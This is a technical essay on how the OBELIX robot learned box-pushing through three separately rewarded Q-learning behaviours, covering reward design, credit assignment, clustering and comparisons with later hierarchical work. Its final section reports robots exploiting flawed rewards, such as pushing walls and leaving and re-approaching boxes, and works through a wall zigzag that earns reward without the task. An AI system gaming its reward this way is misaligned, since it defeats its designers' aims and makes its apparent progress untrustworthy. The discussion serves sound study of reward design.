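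The same problem occurs when a program learns a reward function from people's choices between examples of behaviour. Adding a constant to the function may not change how well it fits those choices, so the data cannot determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that when tasks vary in length, the constant can determine whether ending a task is desirable. The paper's remedy is to follow each finished task with endless steps that earn 0. This fixes the value of having finished at 0, so the program can set the rewards for continuing relative to it.

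Even for a behaviour that never gives up control, adding a constant to the reward can affect how the robot explores. Adding the same amount to all five Q values in a state would not change which one is highest, but the Q values start at 0 whatever the rewards are. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) describes a toy example in which shifting the rewards did not change the best policy but helped the learner find a good policy sooner. A large enough positive shift makes the starting estimates too low, so the learner sticks with actions it has already tried.

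The finder's −1, by contrast, encourages the robot to vary its actions. With Hayes's learning rate of 0.5, the estimated value of the first action the robot tries on an empty floor drops to −0.5, while the four untried actions stay at 0, so the robot will usually try something else the next time it gets the same reading. If the designer added 1 to every finder reward, steps on an empty floor would earn 0 and the robot would lose this reason to vary its actions. A turn that kept an object in view would earn 1, raising its estimated value to 0.5. The robot would then tend to repeat the turn before it had tried driving forward, which would earn 4 if it succeeded.

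### Why 3?

The AAAI-91 paper does not explain why the larger number is 3 rather than 2 or 10, and it reports no runs with other values. Humphrys calls reward functions the "black art" of reinforcement learning and notes that papers often list apparently arbitrary amounts, which may come from long trial and error. The AAAI-91 paper mentions no such process for OBELIX.

The numbers make sense for the three jobs. Most of the floor is empty, so the finder will often have nothing in front of it, and a large reward makes an occasional success stand out. The pusher starts work only once the robot has touched something, so keeping contact is normal and losing it is the mistake to avoid. The unwedger's penalty discourages the robot from straining against a wall when it could turn further. This explains which number should be larger in each case, but not why it should be exactly three times the other.

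The designers had to choose only one ratio for each function, between its two nonzero values, because the default is 0 and the overall scale doesn't matter. A single reward function for several jobs can need many more choices. Humphrys wrote one for a simulated house robot that cleaned up dirt, watched for strangers and put out fires, and it had seven terms ranging in size from 0.1 to 5. When Humphrys split the job among five learners, each could have a reward of 1 for its own good event and 0 otherwise, except the one that had to keep out of the family's way, which could have 0 for a bad event and 1 otherwise.

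Mahadevan and Connell could have used 1 and 0 for OBELIX's behaviours too. Those rewards would still favour keeping hold of the carton while pushing, because losing it would mean missing the rewards for later pushes. The −3 penalises the loss immediately, so the program can link the penalty to the mistake without waiting for credit to pass back from later steps. It is an open question whether this helped the real robot. Extra runs with pusher penalties of 0, 1 and 10 could have shown whether a heavier penalty made OBELIX correct its aim sooner or just made it spend more of its 2,000 steps turning.

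## How each behaviour learned from its reward

The three behaviours all learned by the same procedure, each from its own reward.

### Choosing an action and correcting its estimate

The program chose a random action on one step in ten because a reward corrects only the estimate for the action the robot took. If moving forward went badly the first time, its estimate might fall below those of the other actions, and without random choices the robot might never try it again. Mahadevan and Connell gave the more formal reason that the estimates settle on the right values only if the robot keeps sampling every state.

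In the AAAI-91 paper, the robot seems to make its random choice from all five actions, including the one it rates best, so it would take a different action on 8% of steps. In Hayes's version, it chooses only from the other actions, which makes the figure 10%. The rate never falls, so even a robot that had learned to push perfectly would depart from its best action once every ten to thirteen steps on average.

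Random moves have little effect on the estimates for other actions, because Q-learning values each new state by its best action, whatever the robot does next. If the pusher makes a good push and then loses the box with a random 45-degree turn, the penalty lowers the estimate for the turn but not the push.

With the learning rate of 0.5 and γ of 0.9 from the Edinburgh lecture, the finder's first success works out as follows. The robot is 20 inches from a carton and all estimates are 0. It drives forward, the front NEAR bits come on, and the finder earns 3. The new estimate for going forward is

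0 + 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 1.5

A second success raises it to 2.25 and a third to 2.625. If nothing of value follows, it levels off at 3.

Suppose that after the first success the robot starts from further back, and a forward step brings it to the 20-inch position. The NEAR bits are still off, so the finder gets a reward of −1. But the state it has reached is now worth 1.5, so the estimate for this step becomes 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 0.175, which is positive despite the penalty. If the robot could tell all the distances apart, the estimates for the last four steps of an approach would eventually settle at −0.52, 0.53, 1.7 and 3. Even −0.52 is better than the −10 for searching an empty floor forever.

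### Why a nearer reward should help

Separate rewards should speed up learning because credit has to travel back through fewer actions. If a reward of 1 comes on the nth action, the first action receives no credit until the nth pass, when it receives 0.5ⁿ × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. In the earlier example of turning towards a carton, driving up to it and pushing it, n is 3, so the first action receives about 0.10.

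For a journey of twenty moves, that first credit is about 0.0000001. The estimate grows on later passes but takes 39 of them to reach half its final value. Those passes would take 780 of the 2,000 steps in a learning run, and the robot would have to repeat the same journey each time without a mistake.

With the finder's reward, credit reaches the first move in fewer passes, but the gain is fairly modest because most of the journey still comes before the reward. If the robot moves 3 inches at a time, it comes within NEAR range about six moves before it completes its first push. The finder would therefore earn its reward of 3 on move 14 of the same journey, and credit from that reward would reach the first move on the 14th pass instead of the 20th.

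The gain from separate rewards is much larger for getting unstuck. A single learner that turns away from a wall earns nothing until it has found another carton and pushed it. If getting free takes 3 moves and the search takes 20, credit has to pass back through 23 actions. The unwedger earns its reward as soon as the robot can drive away. For pushing, the split hardly changes the delay, since a single learner also earns a point for each good push.

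These figures assume that every step has a different sensor reading. On open floor, OBELIX would get the same blank reading many times in a row. All those steps would share one estimate, so credit would reach them together, in fewer passes than calculated.

### Finding the first reward

The robot cannot pass credit back to earlier actions until it has received a reward. Whitehead (1991) analysed a Q-learner that starts with every estimate at 0 and receives a reward only on reaching a goal. Until it first reaches the goal, it has no reason to prefer any action, so it moves at random. Whitehead proved that if random moves lead away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal.

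The random walk in the proof is simple enough to work out for particular cases. Suppose the learner starts ten moves from the goal, and each random move takes it one move closer or one move further away, unless it is already at the greatest distance.

| Greatest distance from the goal | Average steps if 50% of moves lead away | Average steps if 55% lead away |
|---|---|---|
| 20 moves | 310 | about 2,500 |
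| 40 moves | 710 | about 146,000 |

When 55% of moves lead away, even the smaller space takes longer on average than a whole OBELIX run. These figures do not transfer directly to a laboratory floor, which is less regular than Whitehead's model, where every action has a fixed result. But four of OBELIX's five actions were turns, so a robot choosing at random would spend 80% of its steps turning in place. The finder's reward was much easier to come across than a push, because the room was cluttered and any object at the right distance would do.

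Whitehead's remedy was a critic who watches the learner and immediately rewards good actions and penalises bad ones. The search time then grows at most in proportion to the number of states, even if the critic comments only occasionally. OBELIX's separate rewards serve a similar purpose, but the proof of this bound assumes that the critic approves only of the best actions. The guarantee does not extend to OBELIX because the finder is also rewarded for driving up to a wall.

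The exponential search time also depends on how the designer sets up the rewards. Koenig and Simmons (1995) proved that Q-learning becomes tractable if the learner is penalised for every action or if its estimates start at suitable values. The finder's −1 on empty floor is close to such a penalty, whereas the single learner received only rewards of 1 and 0. Some of the finder's advantage may therefore come from the penalty, which Mahadevan and Connell could have given to the single learner without splitting the task.

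Lecture notes from the University of Auckland recommend storing a whole episode and making the updates in reverse order, which passes credit back faster. In the example of turning, driving and pushing, the turn would get its 0.10 after one pass instead of three. The notes also suggest storing old experiences and learning from them again, which helps when a robot is slow compared with its computer.

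Another method, Q(λ), keeps a fading record of recent actions and gives each a share of every correction. With the fading parameter λ set to 0.9, the turn would get about 0.33 on the first pass. Wyatt, Hoar and Hayes (1998), in *Design, analysis and comparison of robot learners*, tested this method on a robot learning to push boxes and found that it did significantly better than updating one step at a time. OBELIX used one-step updates for both the single learner and the three behaviours. A single learner with Q(λ) would have been a stronger baseline for comparison with the three behaviours.

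### Sharing updates between similar readings

OBELIX would never encounter many of the possible sensor readings, and assigning credit faster would not have helped with those. Mahadevan and Connell tried two ways of applying what the robot learned from one reading to similar ones.

The simpler method first shortens the reading from 18 bits to 9. It keeps BUMP and STUCK separate and reduces the 16 sonar bits to 7 by merging some neighbouring bits, so that a merged bit is on if any of the originals is on. This leaves 2⁹ = 512 possible readings and, with five actions, 2,560 estimates for each behaviour. However, a merged bit does not show which of its sonars detected something, or how many did, so merging removes some of the evidence that could distinguish a wall from a carton.

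The program measures how different two readings are by a weighted Hamming distance, which is the sum of the weights of the bits in which they differ. Mahadevan and Connell gave BUMP and STUCK a weight of 5 each, each NEAR bit a weight of 2 and every other bit a weight of 1. After every step, the program updates the estimate for the action just taken, both in the current reading and in every reading within a weighted distance of 2.

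The examples below assume that the nine bits include one NEAR and one FAR bit for the front of the robot.

| One reading | Another reading | Weighted distance | Do they share updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only front FAR on | All bits off | 1 | Yes |
| Only front NEAR on | All bits off | 2 | Yes |
| Only front FAR on | Only front NEAR on | 1 + 2 = 3 | No |
| Only BUMP on | All bits off | 5 | No |

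The last row is what the designers intended, because they wanted the robot never to generalise between readings that differ in BUMP or STUCK. Any weight above 2 would have ensured this. If four of the seven sonar bits were NEAR bits and three were FAR bits, each step would update 11 of the 512 readings.

The first row shows a drawback. When the finder earns its first 3 by driving towards a carton in FAR range, the estimate for going forward rises to 1.5 both for that reading and for empty floor. The robot then drives across empty floor, loses 1 and is still on empty floor. If the program corrects both estimates towards the same target, −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35, both drop to 0.925. The robot is now less inclined to approach a carton because it found nothing elsewhere. As long as the weights stay fixed, experience in one situation will keep changing the estimate for the other, however much evidence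 there is that the two differ.

Mahadevan and Connell acknowledged that this method scales badly, because the program has to store every possible state. A table with 512 rows is easy to store, but each extra bit doubles the number of rows, so a robot with 30 bits would need more than a billion.

### Statistical clustering

The alternative was to group readings according to the robot's experience. For each action, the program built a list of clusters, or groups of readings where that action had about the same value. It stored each cluster as one Q value and, for each sensor bit, the probability that the bit is on in that kind of situation.

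A reading must pass two tests to join a cluster. First, its bits must match the cluster closely enough. The program multiplies together p for each bit that is on and 1 − p for each bit that is off, where p is the cluster's probability of that bit being on, and the product must be above a threshold ε. Second, the reading's Q value must differ from the cluster's by less than a threshold δ. If the reading doesn't pass both tests for any existing cluster, the program starts a new one containing only this reading.

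In an invented example with three bits, one cluster for going forward has a Q value of 1.5, and its probabilities of each bit being on are 0.9 for front FAR, 0.2 for front NEAR and 0.1 for BUMP. A reading with only FAR on matches the cluster with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, while a blank reading matches with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. With ε at 0.5, only the FAR reading can join the cluster.

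To value an action, the program averages the Q values of all that action's clusters, weighted by how well each one matches the current reading:

Q(x, a) = Σ P(x ∈ c) Q(c) / Σ P(x ∈ c)

Here P(x ∈ c) is the match between reading x and cluster c, and Q(c) is the cluster's value. Suppose going forward has one other cluster, which represents empty floor and has a Q value of −0.5 and a probability of 0.1 for every bit. The match between the FAR reading and this cluster is 0.081, so going forward has a value of (0.648 × 1.5 − 0.081 × 0.5)/0.729, or about 1.28. For a blank reading, the same formula gives about −0.32. The program can therefore distinguish two situations that the weighted Hamming distance groups together.

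The program also merges two clusters if their Q values differ by less than δ and the straight-line distance between their sets of probabilities, treated as points in space, is below a third threshold, ρ. Merging matters most early on. If the probabilities came only from counting, a cluster with one member would contain only 0s and 1s, and any reading that differed in even one bit would score 0. Hayes mentions that the probabilities can also draw on sensor statistics, which would reduce this effect. With counting alone, two one-member clusters are a distance of 1 apart if they differ in one bit and about 1.41 apart if they differ in two, so a ρ of 1.2 would allow only the closer pair to merge.

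Hayes considers the Hamming method adequate for noise-free simulations and recommends clustering for real robots with noisy sensors. Clustering handles noise by giving each bit a probability, such as 0.8 for a sonar that misses a carton one time in five. Storage is also less of a problem, because each step adds at most one cluster, so a 2,000-step run produces at most 2,000 clusters. However, matching took 40% of the processor's time on Asterix, the Edinburgh robot.

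The thresholds were a bigger difficulty. Mahadevan and Connell reported that several parameters needed fine tuning before the clusters were meaningful. If a cluster gives the likelier value of each of 18 bits a probability of 90%, a reading that matches on every bit scores only 0.9¹⁸, or 0.15, and one mismatch cuts this to 0.017. A threshold ε that is reasonable for three bits would therefore reject every reading at 18.

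Setting δ takes just as much care. In the example above, if the robot drives forward on the FAR reading and earns 3, the estimate rises from 1.28 to about 2.14, which is 0.64 above the cluster's value. With a δ of 0.5, the program would then start a new cluster for a reading that fits the existing cluster well. A larger δ would prevent this but would also let unlike situations merge.

Such a merger is permanent because the program never splits a cluster. The risk is especially high at the start of a run, when the estimates are all close to 0 and the Q-value test can hardly distinguish between situations. Mahadevan and Connell pointed to an algorithm by David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling that splits groups instead of merging them.

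Later researchers also used neural networks for this kind of generalisation. Touzet (1997), in *Neural reinforcement learning for behaviour synthesis*, compared both of OBELIX's methods with neural versions of Q-learning on Khepera, a miniature robot learning to avoid obstacles. The most effective version used a self-organising map, a network that arranges similar inputs close together, and learned more than 40 times faster than basic Q-learning.

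## What the experiments showed about speed

Mahadevan and Connell ran two sets of tests on the real robot. One set measured how well each behaviour learned its own job. The other compared the three behaviours with a single learner that had to learn the whole task. The claim that splitting the task speeds up learning is based on this second set.

### Tests of single behaviours

Each test lasted 2,000 steps and compared four controllers: Q-learning with the weighted Hamming distance, Q-learning with statistical clustering, a hand-written program, and a controller that chose every action at random. The score was the behaviour's average reward, meaning its total reward so far divided by the number of steps it had been in control. Hayes explains that the hand-written program received the same reward a learner would have received for the same action, so all four scores were on the same scale.

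A running average understates how good a learner has become, because its early mistakes still count. Suppose the finder controls the robot for 1,000 steps, averaging −0.5 over the first 500 and 0.82 over the last 500. Its final score is 0.16, well below its recent average.

Both learning methods improved steadily at finding boxes. They finished well above the random controller but below the hand-written program, and the version with clustering ended at 0.16. Mahadevan and Connell reported that, across all three behaviours, the learners ended close to the hand-written program or ahead of it. Any learner that beat the program must therefore have done so at pushing or getting free.

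The scoring somewhat favours the learners, because they trained on the same reward that determined the score, whereas a programmer writes code to do the job itself. For instance, a hand-written finder that turned away from walls would miss rewards of 3 that a learner would collect.

### Reading the percentages

To summarise the results, Mahadevan and Connell converted each final average into a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest possible reward. For the finder with clustering, this gives

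(0.16 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 29%

The percentages are useful for comparing controllers on the same behaviour but misleading across different behaviours, because the finder's rewards range from −1 to 3, while those for the other two behaviours range from −3 to 1.

| Average reward per step | Finder | Pusher or unwedger |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 50% |
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.16 | 29% | 79% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

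A pusher that turned back and forth against a box for the whole run would earn zero reward but score 75%, while a finder that also averaged zero reward would score 25%.

The finder also can't realistically reach 100%, which would require a reward of 3 on every step, so a score of 29% is better than it sounds. In the earlier example, a robot drives straight at a carton from 20 inches away, 3 inches at a time. Its six steps earn a total of 6 under Hayes's version of the reward, an average of 1, so even this faultless approach scores only 50%. If the robot first crosses empty floor for six steps, the average falls to 0 and the score to 25%.

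The random controller did much worse than the others except at getting free. Mahadevan and Connell were not surprised by this exception, since a robot that moves at random soon works itself loose. A rough calculation supports their explanation. A robot squarely facing a wall has to turn about 90 degrees, which takes at least two steps. If a 22-degree turn counts as half a 45-degree one, a controller choosing randomly among the five actions needs about nine steps on average to turn that far in either direction. The extra seven or so steps matter little in a run of 2,000 unless the robot stalls very often.

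The reward also penalises random movement only lightly. If STUCK turns off whenever the robot turns in place, a random controller still facing the wall loses 3 only when it tries to drive forward, which is one step in five. Its average is then −0.6, which converts to a score of 60% before the robot has got free. The unwedger's score is therefore weak evidence of learning, and random turning might have worked nearly as well.

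### Three behaviours against a single learner

For the main comparison, Mahadevan and Connell built a single learner that always controlled the robot. It earned a reward of 1 for each pushing step and 0 for any other step. A step counted as pushing if the robot moved forward, BUMP was on before and after the move, and STUCK was off afterwards. They had tried this approach without success before splitting the task.

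They then counted the steps in a 2,000-step run on which the robot was actually pushing a box.

| Learning method | Single learner | Three behaviours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 35 steps (1.75%) | 72 steps (3.6%) | 2.1 |
| Hamming distance | 27 steps (1.35%) | 65 steps (3.25%) | 2.4 |

Mahadevan and Connell concluded that the split controller was better by at least a factor of two. Using three learners instead of one made far more difference than choosing between clustering and Hamming distance.

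Even the best robot pushed a box on only one step in 28, which Mahadevan and Connell blamed partly on how hard the cartons were to detect with sonar. The low counts help explain why the single learner struggled. If pushes were counted with the same test used for its reward, the learner was rewarded only 27 or 35 times in the whole run, or once every 57 to 74 steps.

Two features of the comparison strengthen the case for splitting. The split robot pushed more even though its finder and unwedger were rewarded for other things, while the single learner was trained directly on pushing steps, the measure used to compare the robots. The split also gave the robot no head start, because every estimate began at 0 and it makes no difference which behaviour is in control while all three are equally untrained. Unless it was luck, the extra pushing must have come from what the behaviours learned.

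### Could it have been luck?

The AAAI-91 paper does not give the number of runs behind each count or how much the counts varied. This matters because a robot with a carton in front of it may push for several steps in a row, so 72 pushing steps represent far fewer than 72 separate successes.

If each count comes from one run and a typical push lasts ten steps, then with clustering the robot with a single learner made about four pushes and the robot with three behaviours made about seven. If a coin toss decided which robot got each of these eleven pushes, the robot with three behaviours would get at least seven of them 27% of the time. Adding the results with Hamming distance brings the totals to about six pushes against fourteen. Coin tosses would favour the three behaviours at least that strongly about 6% of the time, so luck is a less likely explanation for the combined results. If typical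 pushes were shorter, the counts would represent more separate pushes and the evidence would be stronger.

Repeating the runs on the robot would have been slow, and Mahadevan and Connell describe the limited number of trials as an especially acute problem for real robots. Runs are easier to repeat in a simulator. According to Brown University's *CS148 Reading Assignment 6* (1999), a set of questions for students reading about OBELIX, Mahadevan and Connell developed and tested the learning algorithms in a simulator and mentioned some of its deficiencies. The simulator data in the 1992 journal article are therefore useful support for the result, though a simulated carton may not slip or vanish from the sonar as a real one does.

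### What changed along with the rewards

If the difference is real, it could have several causes. The split provided more frequent rewards and a short memory. It also gave each behaviour its own set of estimates, so a bad experience while searching an empty floor could not lower the pusher's estimate for the same sensor reading. The comparison changed all three at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

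Three further runs could have separated them:

| Extra run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A single learner that receives the reward of whichever behaviour would have been in control | More frequent rewards |
| A single learner with two extra bits, showing whether the pusher's and unwedger's timers are running | Short-term memory |
| Three behaviours with a reward only for pushing steps | Separate estimates and fixed switching |

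The AAAI-91 paper reports none of these runs, and two of them are harder to set up than they seem. For the first, a designer could not add the three rewards together on every step. A carton in contact with the robot is too close to turn on the front NEAR bits, so the finder's −1 would cancel the pusher's 1 and a good push would receive no reward. Giving only the reward of the appropriate behaviour avoids this, but the finder's 3 and the pusher's 1 would then be on the same scale, and the single learner might learn to abandon a carton and drive up to something else.

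In the third run, the finder would never receive any reward, because pushing steps occur only after the pusher takes over. The program would have to use the pusher's estimates instead of the finder's to value the handover.

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model turned people's instructions into either a separate reward for each level of a controller or one reward for the whole controller. In a kitchen task, controllers with separate rewards followed an instruction about chopping 92.86% of the time, compared with 10.00% for those with a single reward. A single reward could in principle have expressed the instruction, but only one of the candidates the model wrote did. This suggests that splitting rewards can make them easier to write, which is a different benefit from faster learning with a given reward.

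Mahadevan and Connell acknowledged that they had compared their controller only with a simple single learner and that other ways of dividing the work might perform as well. They planned to test controllers between these two extremes.

### Faster learning or a higher limit

A count over 2,000 steps also doesn't show whether one robot learns faster than another or can eventually learn to do better. The single learner had no memory of recent contact, so it had to treat a carton that had just slipped away like an empty floor whenever the two gave the same sensor reading. It might have trailed the split robot however long it practised. Mahadevan and Connell would have needed the number of pushing steps at several points in the run, or the time each robot took to reach the same level of performance, to show a gain in speed.

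Splitting a task can also speed up learning but worsen final performance. At Delft University of Technology, van Vliet, Caarls and colleagues taught a robot leg to step up onto something, using subgoals that a designer had placed on the way to the real goal. The subgoals halved the learning time, and tests on a real robot gave similar results to the simulation. But the leg performed worse in the end than one that learned without subgoals, because the subgoals ruled out some good solutions. It regained some of that performance when the finished controller could reconsider its choice at every step instead of completing each subtask first.

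For OBELIX, the fixed ranking could impose a similar limit. A single learner with enough memory and practice could discover any policy that the three behaviours can carry out, and some that the ranking rules out. Over 2,000 steps this freedom probably helped very little, because the single learner had barely learned that pushing brings reward.

### Lin's battery-charging robot

Long-Ji Lin at Carnegie Mellon University ran a more demanding test. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (Lin, 1993), a simulated robot had to learn to find a battery charger in a set of three rooms and connect to it. The robot received a reward of 100 for connecting and 0 for everything else. Starting from the furthest room, it needed about a hundred steps.

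Trained as a single learner, the robot started with ten demonstrations and practised for 300 trials. It still could not generally reach the charger from the other two rooms, and it hit obstacles on more than 5% of its steps. Adding a penalty for collisions helped only slightly.

Lin then divided the task into four skills: passing through a door, docking with the charger, following a wall on the left, and following a wall on the right. The robot learned each skill with a separate reward. Another learner then practised choosing among the skills, with the same reward of 100 for connecting to the charger as before.

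With the skills in place, the robot could usually reach the charger from most parts of the two nearer rooms within 20 trials, and it had a nearly optimal method for all three rooms within 60. These trials exclude the practice that went into the skills, but both approaches used similar totals of about 500 steps of demonstration and 40,000 steps of the robot's own experience. Because the totals were similar and the results are averages over seven runs, this is stronger evidence than the OBELIX comparison.

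But the better result depended on a rule for exploration as well as on dividing the task into skills. When the robot could switch skills freely at every step, it kept interrupting itself, wasted much of its practice, and had not learned a good overall policy after 150 trials. The successful version had the same skills and learning settings, plus a rule that made the robot strongly favour staying with a skill until it had achieved that skill's goal or a new skill became applicable.

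In another experiment, the robot practised each skill for only about 300 steps before it began to combine them, and it kept improving them as it worked. It made little progress for 50 trials, then improved rapidly and learned to reach the charger from every room, though it performed slightly worse than the robot that started with fully learned skills. This setup is closer to OBELIX, whose pusher had to learn from the approaches made by a partly trained finder.

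### Where the saving comes from in theory

Lin also worked out how much practice dividing a task could save in a simple grid world. Suppose that learning to reach one goal from anywhere in a space of n cells takes about n² actions. A designer divides the space into k regions. The learner first learns to reach the centre of each region from nearby, which takes about k × m² actions if it explores m cells around each centre. It then learns to travel from centre to centre, which takes about l × k² more actions, where l is the number of steps between neighbouring centres.

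For a flat grid, l is √(n/k) and m is 16n/k. With 10,000 cells, the total is smallest at about 2,000 regions, where it is roughly 22 million actions, compared with 100 million for a learner without regions. The exact numbers mean little because the analysis ignores constant factors. Regions reduce the total because the number of actions needed to learn a space grows with the square of its size, so learning several small spaces takes fewer actions than learning one large one.

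The full saving in learning time requires the learner to practise each part inside its own small space. Lin assumed a "reset operator" that places the learner close to the subgoal it is practising, as a person might do by carrying a robot back to the charger. Without one, learning to reach a subgoal from anywhere is as hard as learning to reach the final goal. The OBELIX experiments had no equivalent, so the pusher could practise only after the robot had found a box itself, and OBELIX could not get the full saving.

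### Better exploration or easier learning?

The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) groups the main claimed benefits of such divisions into exploration, credit assignment and transfer to new situations. Mahadevan and Connell based their main argument on credit assignment, which determines how efficiently a learner learns from the experience it collects through exploration.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) devised a way to separate the two, using a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through a maze or push blocks. Their best controller had two levels. Every ten steps the upper level chose a nearby position as a goal, and the lower level received a reward for getting closer to it. Learners without levels made almost no progress on these tasks.

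They then trained an ordinary learner on the experience that the two-level controller had collected. This "shadow" learner performed about as well as the two-level controller on every task except the maze, one of the four, provided that each update added up the rewards from several steps. It should have failed if levels mainly made learning easier. Two simple exploration methods also let ordinary learners compete with the two-level controller without any borrowed experience. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from better exploration.

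They also describe an earlier study by Jong and colleagues (2008) with a similar result. Exploration was a key benefit there too, but it depended on specially designed skills and a lot of prior knowledge about the task. Most of the remaining advantage came from storing old experiences and learning from them again, which a learner without separate skills could do just as well.

Exploration is a plausible explanation for OBELIX too. A finder that has learned to drive up to objects will meet more cartons, giving the pusher more chances to learn. The single learner would keep wandering until it had learned from pushing that cartons were worth approaching. Mahadevan and Connell could easily have run the shadow test, because every sensor reading already went to a workstation. They could have recorded a run with three behaviours, trained a single learner on the recording, and then let that learner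 control the robot. Q-learning allows this because it can learn from actions another controller chose.

A shadow learner might still have fallen short on OBELIX, because the robot often could not tell a lost carton from an empty floor, and training on good experience does not provide the memory needed to tell them apart. This problem hardly arises in the four-legged robot's tasks. Nachum and colleagues studied cases in which the learner can observe everything relevant, and they note that a policy without levels can then be optimal.

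Recent studies disagree about how much of the gain comes from exploration. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues trained a controller to play the dungeon game NetHack. Like Mahadevan and Connell, they started from several reward functions written in advance, but their controller's upper level could also blend these functions in different proportions. They too attributed the benefit to more exploration, which they contrasted with long-term reasoning.

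By contrast, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports large gains from two-level controllers that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. These controllers do not explore as they learn, so better exploration cannot explain the gains. The paper's explanation is that the best action towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole space, while each level of a divided controller learns a simpler rule. This is closer to Mahadevan and Connell's claim that several simple tasks are easier to learn than one complex task.

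Extra storage is unlikely to explain why OBELIX's divided controller did better. Its three behaviours together had up to three times as many estimates as the single learner, but the robot visited at most 2,000 readings in a run, too few to fill even one table. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the same explanation on systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. One task, Push-T, involves pushing a T-shaped block into place. On the harder of two settings, a system without levels succeeded 17% of the time with 44 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and 15% with 98 million. A two-level system with 94 million succeeded 61% of the time, so extra capacity did not account for the gain.

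The quality of the division matters as well. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared three ways of controlling a real robot to put fruit in the right places. One used a single model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. The other two added a planner that gave this model one step at a time, one with naive design choices and one with carefully tested ones. Over five trials, the single model placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly, the naive version 9 and the carefully tested one 12. With so few fruits, the difference between 9 and 12 could easily be luck, but the difference between 3 and 12 is much less likely to be.

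## How a behaviour can earn its reward and fail the task

A rising learning curve shows that a robot is collecting more reward, but not that it is getting better at pushing boxes. The difference was clear in a second robot, built in Edinburgh a few years after OBELIX.

### Asterix

John Hoar built Asterix for a master's degree at the University of Edinburgh and gave it OBELIX's task. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to a Real Robot Task* (Hoar, 1996) describes building the robot, writing the software that connected it to a workstation, and testing its main sensors, infrared detectors. Like OBELIX, Asterix was behaviour-based. Hoar tried two learning methods on it, Z-learning and Q(λ), the version of Q-learning that shares each correction among recent actions. The robot learned to push boxes, in a way Hoar called "slightly sub-optimal".

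Hayes reported that Asterix sometimes had a good learning curve while it pushed walls instead of boxes, found boxes and then moved away from them, or raced around as fast as it could. Hayes blamed the difficulty of designing a good reward function and warned students that a learner will always exploit a flawed one. He advised them to test a robot on the real task even when its learning curve is rising properly.

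Hayes does not say which rewards Asterix had at the time, so these failures may not have come from the rewards that Mahadevan and Connell wrote for OBELIX. The lecture includes pseudocode for the finder, but it probably describes OBELIX, because it tests a front sonar and Asterix relied mainly on infrared.

The failures suggest what kinds of reward could have caused them. If a robot earns points for driving forward in contact with something, it may earn as many from a wall as from a box until its wheels stall. If it earns points for arriving at a box, it can earn them again by leaving and coming back. A reward for covering ground favours speed. Hoar may have used rewards like these, but this is a guess based only on the behaviour.

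### Internal and external measures

Hoar concluded that judging a controller takes both internal and external measures of success. An internal measure is the reward that the learner collects. An external measure is how well an observer sees it do the job. Hoar, Wyatt and Hayes (1997), in *Multiple Evaluation Techniques for Robot Learning*, added a second distinction, between quantitative and qualitative descriptions, and recommended using both kinds. OBELIX can supply an example of each combination:

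| | Quantitative | Qualitative |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The finder's average reward per step | Whether the readings in a cluster have anything sensible in common |
| External | The number of steps spent pushing a box | An observer's note that the robot keeps driving up to walls |

Hoar and colleagues used four methods, drawn from psychology, ethology (the study of animal behaviour), machine learning, statistics and engineering, to analyse a robot that learned to push boxes. An ethologist's approach would have quickly revealed all three of Asterix's failures. Someone who logs each time the robot approaches, pushes or leaves an object will notice that the object is a wall, regardless of the reward total.

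A year later, the same three researchers argued in *Design, analysis and comparison of robot learners* that measuring a learning method's performance in absolute terms would require measuring the complexity of the task, which depends on the robot, the job and the surroundings together. They decided that this was too difficult in practice, and that progress would have to come from comparing one learner with another. By that standard, the comparison between OBELIX's three behaviours and the single learner is more useful than the percentages for the separate behaviours, which were meant to place each one on a scale from worst to best.

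Even the count of pushing steps may not have been fully independent of the robot's program. Mahadevan and Connell counted steps on which the robot "was actually pushing a box", but they do not say whether a person or the program did the counting. The program tested for a push using BUMP, which comes on within about 4 inches of an object, so a robot that drives from 4 inches to 1 inch away from a wall would pass the test without touching anything.

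If each forward move covers 3 inches, about a third of head-on approaches to a wall would add one false push. The finder's reward encourages the robot to approach walls, so false pushes could have raised the three behaviours' count more than the single learner's. An observer recording the real pushes by hand would have shown whether this happened.

### A zigzag along a wall

Mahadevan and Connell reported none of Asterix's failures in OBELIX. But they specified their rewards and sensor ranges precisely enough for a reader to work out where a robot could collect reward without doing the job. The following examples were worked out this way, not observed. They assume that the robot moves forward 3 inches at a time, turns by exactly the angle requested, and has narrow sonar beams.

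Suppose the finder is in control and the robot is heading at 45 degrees towards a long wall, 20 inches away along its path. It drives towards the wall, turns away before touching it, drives out again and turns back. The result depends on which version of the finder's reward the program used.

| Moves | Reward if the bits only have to be on | Reward if the bits have to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Forward three times, to 17, 14 and 11 inches | 3 + 3 + 3 | 3 + 0 + 0 |
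| Two 45-degree turns away from the wall | −1 − 1 | −1 − 1 |
| Forward three times, away from the wall | −1 − 1 − 1 | −1 − 1 − 1 |
| Two 45-degree turns back towards the wall | −1 − 1 | −1 − 1 |
| Total for ten steps | 2 | −4 |

After the ten steps, the robot is the same distance from the wall and facing the same way, but a little further along, so it can repeat them until it reaches the end of the wall. In the version where the bits only have to be on, it averages 0.2 per step without ever coming near a carton, slightly more than the 0.16 that OBELIX's finder averaged with clustering. In the other version it loses points, but fewer than the 1 per step it would lose by wandering across empty floor.

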